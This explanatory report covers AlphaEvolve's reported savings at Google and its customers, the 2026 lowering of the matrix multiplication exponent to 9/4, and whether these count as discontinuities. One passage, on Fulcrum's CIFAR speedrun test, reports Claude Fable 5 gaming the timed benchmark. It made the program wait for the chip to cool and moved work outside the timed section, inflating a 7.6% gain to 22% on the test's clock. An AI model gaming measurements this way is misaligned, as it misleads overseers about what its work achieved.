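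The stronger defence of AlphaEvolve is its breadth. Gerbicz's construction works for one problem, and a packing formula for a handful. Georgiev and colleagues covered 67 problems with one system, and usually spent only a few hours preparing each. No one has tried to do the same with a solver or with plain sampling. For a mathematician who wants a quick idea of whether a bound can be improved, this breadth matters more than who holds the record.

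However, the few hours don't include the time spent learning to use the system well. Georgiev and colleagues say they got better at writing prompts as they went along, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts put in significant effort over many months. Much of that effort went into discovering constraints they had forgotten to state and scores that rewarded the wrong thing. Someone using a standard solver also has to state the problem correctly, but only once, and the solver doesn't rewrite its own search in ways that could exploit a badly designed score.

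## What have AlphaEvolve's algorithms saved in practice?

Google also runs AlphaEvolve on its own software and chips, where a better algorithm saves computing time instead of setting a record. Novikov and colleagues describe four cases, and all the measurements are Google's own:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Gain | In use by May 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | the rule Google was using | recovers 0.7% of computing resources | yes, in all Google's data centres |
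| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | a rule that experts had designed | 23% faster on average, 1% less training time | yes |
| Attention code for one large model | the compiler's optimised output | 32% faster | not reported |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU chip | the engineers' optimised design | fewer bits, no figure for space or power | planned for a coming chip |

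None of these gains comes from the 48-multiplication scheme or from AlphaEvolve's other schemes for small matrices.

### Filling machines evenly

Borg, the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has to place each job on a machine with enough free processing power and memory. A machine that has run out of one can't take another job, so whatever it has left of the other is stranded.

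AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that ranks the machines able to run a job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processors and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the highest score. The last two terms add up to least when c and m are equal, so the rule prefers machines that would use up both resources at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 5 processors and 64 GB free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.25, and scores about −4.56. The rule picks the first machine, which still has room for another identical job. The second would have been left with 48 GB of free memory but only one free processor.

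AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator, using past records of Google's jobs and machines. The researchers then checked the best rule on more recent records before introducing it everywhere, and measurements in the data centres matched the simulator's results. The 0.7% is equivalent to seven extra machines for every thousand. According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule had been running for over a year by May 2025.

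Google also considered deep reinforcement learning, the approach behind AlphaTensor and AlphaDev. It chose AlphaEvolve's rule because the rule performed better and because engineers can read its few lines of code, predict what the code will do and fix it if something goes wrong.

### How 23% becomes 1%

The Gemini result concerns a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations before and after the multiplication. Engineers can either interrupt their work to test many sizes for every new shape or write a general rule for choosing the size, which is difficult.

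AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the kernel's tile sizes, timing each version on real TPUs. The researchers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the other half for testing. Because the rule only chooses tile sizes, it cannot make the matrix product wrong.

The kernel is one part of training, and a faster kernel does nothing for the rest. If it runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its previous time, a saving of 18.7%. If the kernel's share of the total training time is f, then

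```
f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01
f = 0.01 / 0.187 = 0.053
```

In a 100-day training run, the kernel would have taken about 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 days after it. If "23% faster" instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its original share of training time was 4.3%. The 1% saving is also rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. At the central estimate of 5.3%, eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%. The same limit applied to AlphaDev's sorting routines on long lists.

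The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues write in the white paper that tuning this kernel used to take several months and now takes days of automated experiments, though in their announcement they write that it used to take weeks.

### The attention code and the chip

Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. AlphaEvolve edited the code for this step after the compiler had optimised it, in a form that engineers don't normally modify. Its changes made the attention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and outputs 15% faster.

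Both figures apply to one configuration of one model running on graphics processors. Novikov and colleagues don't report a speedup for the whole model. If the kernel took a fifth of the model's running time, for example, the 32% speedup would save about 5% overall. They mention building the changes into compilers only as a possibility.

The circuit result is the weakest of the four. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the circuit's description in Verilog, a chip design language, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that later turns such descriptions into hardware found the same improvement independently. AlphaEvolve made the change earlier in the design process, but it probably didn't improve the finished chip.

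Google's later descriptions sound more impressive. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) credits the system with "discovering more efficient arithmetic circuits". In May 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist at the time, described a circuit in the next TPUs as counterintuitive yet efficient. He may have meant a newer circuit, but Google has not published measurements for that one either.

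### Newer figures from Google and its customers

In the same May 2026 announcement, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing TPUs. They also give new results for three kinds of software:

- Spanner, Google's large-scale database, writes more data to storage than users ask it to, because it keeps reorganising what it has stored. A new rule for this reduced the ratio of data written to data requested by 20%.
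- New compiler strategies reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.
- AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to remove from a cache, a small, fast memory, in two days. Similar work had previously taken people months.

Like the 23% for the Gemini kernel, these numbers measure improvements to one part of a system, whereas the 1% is for training as a whole. A database that writes 20% less data is not necessarily 20% faster or cheaper. The baselines are also unclear. Google was already using machine learning for some compiler decisions in 2021, according to *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a talk on using AlphaEvolve for compilers, and the announcement does not specify whether the 9% comes on top of that.

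Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025. Beyer (2026) announced its general release on 9 July 2026 in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. Customers can run the evaluator on their own computers and send only the scores back to Google.

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, collected results from early customers, including these:

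| Customer | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, payments | training a large model | twice as fast, after nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks |
| FM Logistic | routes in a warehouse | 10.4% better, saving over 15,000 km of staff travel |
| JetBrains, programming tools | speed of its code editor | 15–20% better |
| Kinaxis, supply-chain software | forecasting, in early tests | over 22% more accurate, over 90% less running time |
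| Coolblue, online shop | 28-day sales forecasts | error down by over 5% after 200 rounds |

The percentages are hard to compare without knowing the scale. An earlier Google announcement describes FM Logistic's saving as annual, so if the 10.4% refers to distance, staff had together been covering about 144,000 km a year, or about 400 km a day.

The gap between Klarna's doubling and Gemini's 1% may partly reflect how much room for improvement the original code left. Google's engineers had spent years on Gemini's training, and Klarna's starting point is not public. FM Logistic does say its routes were already highly optimised.

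All these results appear in Google's own publicity, and Google has no reason to include customers who gained nothing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer to write code for graphics processors. It was more reserved, calling the trial "an encouraging first step" without giving a speedup.

### Outside evidence and Hiverge

Nobody outside Google appears to have measured the savings in its data centres or in Gemini's training. Davis found them impressive in June 2025, but said Google had given too little information for an in-depth evaluation. Outside comparisons such as *CodeEvolve* use published benchmark problems, so they can't confirm the savings either.

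The closest outside test involves a different system, from the company Hiverge. Its founders are Alhussein Fawzi, who led the work on AlphaTensor and FunSearch and contributed to AlphaEvolve's early stages; Bernardino Romera-Paredes, the lead author of the FunSearch paper; and Hamza Fawzi, a Cambridge mathematician. Kahn (2025), in *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company*, reported its launch in September 2025, with Dean among the investors. Dina (2026), in *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge*, reported a much larger round in December 2026, which Nvidia joined.

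Hiverge's system, the Hive, also generates and tests programs, evolving them to score better on a customer's measure of success. It has helped Airbus plan which pictures its observation satellites should take while keeping their movement to a minimum. Alhussein Fawzi argues that most of the economic value lies in algorithms made for one company's problem rather than in better general-purpose ones. AlphaEvolve's record at Google fits this view. The scheduling rule suits Google's mix of jobs and machines, while the well-known 4×4 scheme has no reported use there.

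Hiverge also set a record in a public contest where outsiders can rerun the code. The task is to train a network to recognise small images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, with 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one Nvidia A100 chip. Jordan (2024) set an early mark in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* and later reached 2.59 seconds, which Hiverge lowered to 1.98 seconds.

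The research group Fulcrum then asked three language models to beat Hiverge's time, and published the results in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Each model had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could not improve Hiverge's program, but Claude Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. Its program trained on shrunken images first and switched to full-size ones later. This technique was familiar from other image contests, but nobody had used it in this one.

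### Do the gains feed on themselves?

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and has cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google can use that saving to finish the same model slightly sooner or to train it slightly more in the same time. Only the extra training could make Gemini more capable and so improve AlphaEvolve's suggestions, which could then improve the next Gemini.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and estimate that each turn of the loop takes months. If every turn cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 turns, or more than 30 years at two turns a year. If each turn saved only half as much as the one before, the total would never reach 2%. The loop's importance therefore depends on whether later gains are as large as the first ones.

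There are good reasons to think the savings could be larger. The kernel took only about a twentieth of the training time, and if every other part could also be made 1.23 times as fast, training would take 19% less time. Each new chip needs new tile sizes and kernels, so the tuning has to be repeated, and a system that tunes a kernel in days can cover many that engineers would never have got round to. Stronger models may also find improvements that weaker ones miss. In a small example from Fulcrum's test, Opus 4.8 listed the idea of starting with smaller images but wrongly assumed that the existing program already used it.

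On the other hand, each piece of code can only be improved so far. Exhaustive searches proved that AlphaDev's three-item sorting routine can't be made shorter with the same instructions. The contest results suggest a similar limit, though with less certainty. Jordan's later work and Hiverge's each cut the previous time by more than a fifth, while Fable's cut was about a third as large. In its best run, Fable estimated that its program was within about 10 milliseconds of the fastest time its design allowed.

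The test's software prompted Fable to keep going anyway, and it cut another 9 milliseconds by making the program wait 60 seconds before the clock started, to let the chip cool. It also moved some of the work to before the timed part. By the end of the runs, the test's own clock showed a 22% improvement, but Fulcrum accepted only the 7.6% after an audit and 200 repeat measurements.

Google's published figures don't show gains building up either. They look like many separate one-time gains. The 0.7% is a steady saving from one change, not a rate of growth. The December 2025 announcement only repeated results from the previous May. The May and July 2026 announcements added new areas where AlphaEvolve had helped, but no further reduction in Gemini's training time. Google may have kept later gains to itself, so their absence from the announcements is weak evidence that there were none.

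Fulcrum's experience also suggests that human work could slow the loop down. The larger the research task, the harder it is to write a test that a model can't satisfy in some useless way. A kernel's running time is easy to measure, for example, but a whole training run has no equally simple score. Fulcrum expects this difficulty to be a serious obstacle to having models train a leading successor on their own.

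## Who lowered the matrix multiplication exponent in 2026, and how?

AI lowered the best upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent ω twice in 2026. In August, researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities used AlphaEvolve to help bring it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. In October, OpenAI published an unreleased model's proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The second reduction was about 750 times as large as the first, and it required a new mathematical idea.

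### The bound from 1969 to 2025

Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the successive bounds by year of publication. These are the main ones:

| Year | Researchers | Upper bound on ω | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | seven multiplications for 2×2 matrices |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 | schemes with a tiny error |
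| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | several separate products computed together |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | the laser method |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | a stronger laser method and a better starting tensor |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 | refinement of the 1990 method |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 | refinement |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.372864 | refinement |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.372860 | refinement |
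| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | refinement |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371552 | refinement |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | refinement |

The refinements after 1990 lowered the bound by only 0.004 in total.

### Why the laser method leads to a numerical search

Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, explains the laser method using Strassen's own example. Suppose a program has the numbers x₀, x₁, …, x_q and y₀, y₁, …, y_q, and needs the sum x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ for every i from 1 to q. Computing these sums directly takes 2q multiplications. With a small number λ, q + 1 are enough:

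```
(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) = x₀y₀ + λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) + λ²xᵢyᵢ
```

Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by λ leaves the required sum plus an error of λxᵢyᵢ. With x₀ = 2, y₀ = 3, xᵢ = 5, yᵢ = 7 and λ = 0.001, the result is 29.035 instead of 29. Schemes with this error still give valid bounds on the exponent, because a standard calculation removes λ at the end. The program computes x₀y₀ only once, because it is the same for every i.

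These sums look like a matrix product. Multiplying the row (x₀, y₀) by a 2×q matrix with the yᵢ in its first row and the xᵢ in its second gives x₀yᵢ + y₀xᵢ. If q + 1 multiplications were enough for this product, the formula for rectangular schemes would give an exponent of 3 log(q + 1) / log(2q), which is below 2.322 for q = 3. But the product's second term is y₀xᵢ instead of xᵢy₀, so, like Winograd's 1968 method, this would fail when the entries are matrix blocks, which need not commute.

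Strassen therefore repeated the construction many times. This produces a huge number of genuine matrix products, but they share some of their entries. The laser method discards products until the remaining ones share none, and Schönhage's 1981 result then turns those into a bound on the exponent. For Strassen's sums, the best choice is q = 5, which gives 2.479. This bound is worse than 2.322 because the method discards so many products.

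Coppersmith and Winograd started from a richer tensor, whose repetitions contain matrix products of several kinds, and they had to choose what share of each kind to keep. Some choices give better bounds because they leave more or larger products. Later researchers divided the products into finer and finer kinds, which added more shares to choose. Nobody has a formula for the best choice, so a computer has to search for a good one. Any shares that meet the required conditions prove a bound, even if they aren't the best, and a program can check those conditions exactly.

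The search grows quickly with each level of this division. At the third level, the program describes parts of the products by strings of four digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 81 strings. At the fourth level, the strings have eight digits, which gives 6,561.

Even a perfect search could not have lowered the bound much. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad version of the laser method, applied to Coppersmith and Winograd's tensors, cannot give a bound below 2.3078.

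### AlphaEvolve's part in the August result

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) extended this search to the fourth level in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The team included Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, who shared the 2025 record. That record came from a search at the third level with about 25,000 parameters, compared with about 7 million at the fourth.

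They first reformulated the problem so that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, could solve it. The main obstacle was that shares can't be negative and have to add up to 1, and an ordinary small adjustment can break these rules. The new program instead adjusts numbers that can take any value, then converts them into shares that always follow the rules. For example, it raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so 0, 0 and 0.693 become ¼, ¼ and ½.

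The second obstacle was speed. The earlier program worked through a tree of kinds and sub-kinds one branch at a time, and the branches were too irregular for a graphics processor to handle together. Dupont and colleagues added dummy branches until the tree fitted into regular arrays. The number of parameters grew to as much as three times the original, but the processor could then update many of them at once.

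Gradient descent at the fourth level lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the optimisation program. The evaluator ran each version for about five hours on one graphics processor and scored it by the bound it reached. Each new version started from the best solution its parent had found, as in the search mode that Georgiev and colleagues used. AlphaEvolve's changes increased the total reduction to about 0.000162, so they contributed about 0.000065, or 40% of the total.

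Even this 40% may overstate what AlphaEvolve's ideas contributed. Each version continued from an earlier solution, so the later ones also benefited from more computing time. Dupont and colleagues don't report how far their original program would have got with the same extra time.

To turn the result into a proof, they rounded the final shares to exact fractions and recalculated everything without rounding errors. Logarithms can't be written as exact fractions, so the checking program replaced each with a slightly less favourable fraction.

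Dupont and colleagues describe their improvement as similar in size to most of those since 1990. That slightly overstates it, since five of the seven refinements in the table were larger, though the 2025 one was only about a third larger. They expect that this approach can produce further modest gains, but that a large one "likely requires new mathematical ideas".

Modest gains followed within weeks. A set of parameters released publicly under the name BSD gave a bound of 2.371169353. On 6 October, Zadeh reached 2.37115924, about 0.000018 below the August bound. Zadeh used the same parameters in several parts of the tree and so needed only 212,820 of them, about 3% as many as Dupont and colleagues used. Some parameters affect only rare parts of the construction, so gradient descent barely moves them. Zadeh rescaled these parameters and used a standard method that also accounts for how the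 gradient changes.

An ordinary optimisation method designed for this problem could therefore improve on AlphaEvolve's result. But Zadeh started from Dupont and colleagues' formulation and knew the number to beat, an advantage that many of AlphaEvolve's other challengers also had.

### OpenAI's new idea

Also on 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model, including three preprints on the exponent. According to Li, the first refined the laser method and improved the bound only slightly, the second brought it below 2.258, and the third lowered it to 9/4.

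The second and third preprints share an idea that Li calls the *untwisting lemma*. It applies to matrix products of the same shape that contribute to the same outputs. They can be hard to combine because the same index may number the rows in one product and the columns in another. Strassen's method deals with this by discarding products until the rest are separate. The lemma shows that the products can instead be merged into one larger matrix product, with an overhead that becomes negligible when the construction is repeated many times.

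For Strassen's sums, an example from 1986, the new lemma gives the bound of 2.322 that the mismatch between xᵢy₀ and y₀xᵢ had ruled out. This is lower than every bound in the table. The lemma's proof is short and uses an asymmetric form of the laser method that specialists already knew. OpenAI's model went further by replacing Strassen's sums with polynomial multiplication. The second preprint mainly uses very short polynomials with the higher powers cut off, and the third uses complete polynomials of any length.

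OpenAI's proof of the exponent 9/4 shows that suitable algorithms exist but does not construct one. Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Pass's constructive proof followed three days later.

### Four products from two multiplications

Pass begins with the task of multiplying one polynomial, A, by many others. The method packs c + 2 polynomials into c new ones, multiplies each of these by A, and recovers c + 2 products using only additions, subtractions and shifts. In the smallest case c is 2, and A, P₁, P₂, P₃ and Q are single numbers:

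```
E₁ = P₁ + (Q − P₂)z
E₂ = P₂ − P₃z

A·E₁ + z·A·E₂ = AP₁ + AQ·z − AP₃·z²
```

The two terms containing P₂ cancel, so the middle coefficient is AQ. The fourth product, AP₂, is the first coefficient of A·E₂. For example, let A = 2, P₁ = 3, P₂ = 5, P₃ = 7 and Q = 4. The two multiplications give 6 − 2z and 10 − 14z, and the combined expression is 6 + 8z − 14z². Its coefficients give the products 6, 8 and, after a change of sign, 14. The remaining product, 10, is the first coefficient of the second multiplication.

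This case saves nothing, because E₁ and E₂ have two coefficients each, so multiplying them by A takes four ordinary multiplications. But when the polynomials are longer, the new polynomials still have only one extra coefficient each. If A and the P polynomials each have 100 coefficients and c is 300, 300 multiplications involving polynomials with 101 coefficients give 302 products. One of these, AQ, is incomplete because only its middle coefficients fit in the free space. The rest of AQ overlaps with other products, and Pass uses a small parameter like λ to separate them.

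One step therefore multiplies the number of products by 1 + 2/c and the length of the polynomials by about 1 + 3/c. Pass builds up the gain by repeating the step with polynomials in many variables. For example, with two variables and c = 4, 16 multiplications give 36 results, and 26 of them have the form that the rest of the construction needs. Another technique removes the requirement that all the products share the same A. Pass then combines three versions of the construction, one for each dimension of a matrix product.

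With 2d variables, each round increases the size of the matrices by a factor of about (1 + 2/c)^(4d), and the number of multiplications by about (1 + 3/(c − 1))^(6d). The small losses along the way matter less and less as d grows. The exponent is the logarithm of the second factor divided by the logarithm of the first, so d cancels:

```
exponent = 1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)
```

For any fixed c, the construction gives algorithms with exponents as close to this value as desired:

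| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.691 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

At c = 2 this is no better than the usual method, but at c = 10 it beats every bound from the laser method. When c is large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the exponent approaches 1.5 × 3/2 = 9/4.

OpenAI first proved the bound for complex numbers. Pass's algorithm uses only whole numbers. Maier reports that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every field, including arithmetic mod 2.

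These algorithms, like those from the laser method, are useless at practical sizes. Getting the exponent close to 9/4 takes many variables and many rounds, and each additional variable or round increases the constant factor. If the constant factors were equal, the October reduction would save about 81% of the work for matrices with a million rows, and the August one about 0.2%.

### Why no algorithm can do better

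An upper bound doesn't rule out a better algorithm. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam proved that OpenAI's type of argument can't give an exponent below 9/4, but another type might, just as OpenAI's argument went below the limit of the laser method. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. The best lower bounds were of the form 2.5n² multiplications, which is compatible with an exponent of 2.

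OpenAI's 111-page proof of 24 November rules out any algorithm with an exponent below 9/4. Maier describes it as a proof by contradiction. It assumes that such an algorithm exists and uses it to shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would eventually make the network smaller than a minimum that OpenAI's model proved separately, so the algorithm can't exist. The number 9/4 comes from a geometric picture in which the three indices of a matrix product are the corners of a triangle. The critical case connects them with three arms of equal length.

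The theorem also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are allowed. This bound is weak for small matrices. For 4×4 matrices it is only 12, while the best known scheme uses 48, and it exceeds 2.5n² only when n is above 625. It therefore doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme, or any other record for small matrices, can be improved.

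OpenAI also wrote a version of the proof in Lean. The checked theorem is that programs using only addition, subtraction and multiplication have an exponent of exactly 9/4 over every field. It doesn't cover division or the minimum for each size. Strassen proved in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent of ordinary matrices over infinite fields.

On 5 December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported an independent check of the Lean proof, which has more than 250,000 lines. The site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and ran it through two separate checking programs. Both accepted it, and the site found no missing steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

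Go Check Yourself also used the result about networks to show that, in ordinary circuits of logic gates that test whether all the words in a list are different, the number of gates has to grow faster than the length of the list. According to the site, the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams told New Scientist that this had been a long-standing barrier.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the lower bound more shocking than the value of ω. He had not expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP. He had long doubted colleagues who were sure that ω equals 2, since he saw no strong argument either way. He was also surprised that ω turned out to be a simple fraction.

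### How the model worked

OpenAI used a general reasoning model, a language model trained to work through many kinds of problems. AlphaEvolve could help with the exponent only after mathematicians had turned the problem into a search with a numerical score. No such score existed for the untwisting lemma or for the proof that 9/4 is the minimum.

OpenAI has released few details of how its model reached these results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result in the October release took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

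These low averages leave out the failures. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

The averages also don't show how much work it took to lower the exponent. The three preprints on the exponent gave bounds just below the old record, then 2.258, then 2.25, which suggests that the model or its users built on earlier attempts. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so for most of the others, outsiders can't tell what the model tried first or how much people guided it.

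OpenAI's model has also improved on the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm from the 1960s that converts N samples of a signal into frequencies in about N log N steps. Aaronson reports that, on the same day as the lower bound for ω, OpenAI released a proof that the number of basic linear operations needed grows roughly as N times the square root of log N, and that no method of this kind can do better. For a million samples, log N is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, though the constant factors may again cancel the improvement.

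Google DeepMind has also used general models this way. In November 2026 it presented new algorithms for quantum computers, which teams of Gemini 4 agents had found.

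## Were these results discontinuities or incremental gains?

AI lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent by 0.00016 in August 2026 and by 0.12 in October. Whether either counts as a jump depends on how fast the bound would have fallen anyway. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has a method for making such comparisons, which it applied to ships, telegraphs, explosives and other technologies to find out how often progress is sudden and whether to expect sudden progress in AI.

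### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived:

```
years early = size of the advance / earlier progress per year − years since the last record
```

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been two units a year. A new record of 800 is 100 years of progress made in five, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if the advance came between 10 and 100 years early, and large if it came at least 100 years early. It calls a discontinuity robust if its researchers judge that the advance clearly broke with an established trend, rather than just departing from a line drawn through scattered data.

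Subtracting the waiting time matters for records that stand for decades. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also requires at least two points before a record, so that there is a trend to compare it with. When that trend has clearly changed speed, the researchers usually measure the rate before the record only from the time of the change.

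They assume that progress is linear or exponential unless the data clearly show otherwise, and whether they find a discontinuity can depend on this assumption. Under that assumption, one measure of the size of British warships has eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876. If the ships' growth was hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential, there are none.

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities in 38 trends, counting only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust. AlexNet, the neural network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012, did not produce even a moderate one, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 contain no discontinuities either, but they leave out AlphaZero because DeepMind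 never released it.

### The exponent

From 1990 to 2025 the bound on the exponent fell from 2.375477 to 2.371339, or by about 0.000118 a year. At that rate, the 0.000162 that Dupont and colleagues gained with AlphaEvolve's help equals 1.4 years of progress. Their result came about a year after the previous record, so it was a few months ahead of that rate. OpenAI's gain of 0.121, two months later, equals about 1,000 years of progress.

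The bounds and dates that Zadeh lists allow the same calculation with other baselines:

| Baseline period | Fall per year | August gain is worth | October gain is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1990 | 0.0206 | 3 days | 6 years |
| 1969–2025 | 0.0078 | 8 days | 16 years |
| 1990–2025 | 0.000118 | 1.4 years | 1,025 years |
| 2014–2021 | 0.0000006 | 264 years | 197,000 years |
| 2021–2025 | 0.00038 | 5 months | 319 years |

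The answers differ so much because 99% of the fall between 1969 and 2025 happened before 1990. After that, the average pace was about 170 times slower, so an average over the whole period doesn't represent the pace before or after 1990. AI Impacts' practice is to start the baseline where a trend changed speed, which here is 1990. By that measure, the October result is a large discontinuity. This conclusion looks robust, since every baseline in the table that starts in 1990 or later gives at least 300 years.

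Still, the 1,000 years are not an estimate of how long people would have needed. At the pace since 1990, the bound would have taken about 540 years just to reach 2.3078, the limit for a broad version of the laser method. Nobody can predict from small refinements when a new idea will come.

A slow trend also makes small gains look large. In 2023 Duan, Wu and Zhou lowered the bound by 0.001, which was 9.8 years early by the average pace since 1990, just short of a moderate discontinuity. Human researchers had also produced a big jump before. Schönhage's 1981 bound was 0.258 lower than the previous one, more than twice OpenAI's gain, and came about 92 years early by the average pace since 1969.

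OpenAI's proof that no algorithm can go below 9/4 means that we can also measure each advance by the share of the remaining distance it covered. The refinements from 1990 to 2025 covered 3.3% of the distance from the 1990 bound to 9/4. The August result covered 0.13% of what was then left, and by October the bound had reached 9/4.

There was a similar jump for rectangular matrices. Multiplying an n×m matrix by an m×n matrix takes at least about n² operations, because the result has n² entries. Researchers want to know how large m can be, as a power of n, before the number of operations starts to grow faster than n². *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives 0.321 as the best power from the laser method and 0.465 from OpenAI's earlier preprint, and reaches 0.5 with the ideas behind the 9/4 proof. For n = 1,000,000, going from 0.321 to 0.5 raises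 m from about 85 to 1,000.

But both measures are far from what people want from a multiplication algorithm, which is speed. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how close they were to the purpose of the work. It found large discontinuities in 11 of 16 trends in some feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six trends in how well a product did its job. Nuclear weapons produced a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but no clear one in the cost of an explosion of a given size. The exponent is a feature, like energy per unit of weight. The new algorithms are useless at practical sizes, so OpenAI's result has not shortened the time to multiply any real pair of matrices.

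### Small matrices, sorting and mathematical records

Small matrices need their own baseline because the search for fast schemes split into two subfields after Strassen, as Quanta Magazine (2022) describes. For small matrices, dividing an improvement by the past rate of progress often fails as a measure of how early it came. The record for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers stood at 49 multiplications from 1969 until AlphaEvolve reached 48 in 2025, if we leave aside Kaporin's announcement six months earlier. The rate of progress before the new record was therefore zero, so any improvement would count as infinitely early.

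AI Impacts would exclude this record because it has too few earlier data points, which seems right. The number of multiplications can fall only in whole steps, so a flat record does not mean nothing was happening. If the natural pace were a drop of one multiplication every 20 years, the 48-multiplication result would have arrived 36 years late.

The improvements look ordinary in formats with a longer history. For 5×5 matrices of ordinary numbers, the record fell from 98 multiplications in 2021 to 97 in December 2022 and 93 in February 2025. At the earlier pace, the last step would have taken four to eight years, but it took a little over two. That step, the largest in the series, came from Moosbauer and Poole's symmetric random walks, which involve no learning.

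The mathematical records give a mixed picture:

| Record | Advance | Worth at the earlier pace | Time since last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve | 592 to 593 | 4 years | 3 years |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions, EinsteinArena's agents | 593 to 604 | 43 years | 1 year |
| Minimum overlap, AlphaEvolve | 0.380927 to 0.380924 | at most 2 months | 9 years |
| Sums and differences, AlphaEvolve | 1.1447 to 1.1584 | unknown, only one earlier point | 18 years |
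| Sums and differences, Gerbicz | 1.1584 to 1.1731 | 19 years | about two weeks |

For the minimum overlap problem, the table spreads the 2016 gain over all 61 years since Erdős posed the problem. This favors AlphaEvolve because it leaves out any earlier progress. None of AlphaEvolve's three results counts as a discontinuity. Gerbicz's construction does, and so do the 11 spheres if we count them as one advance, though several agents added them in stages. Neither classification is robust, because there are so few earlier data points.

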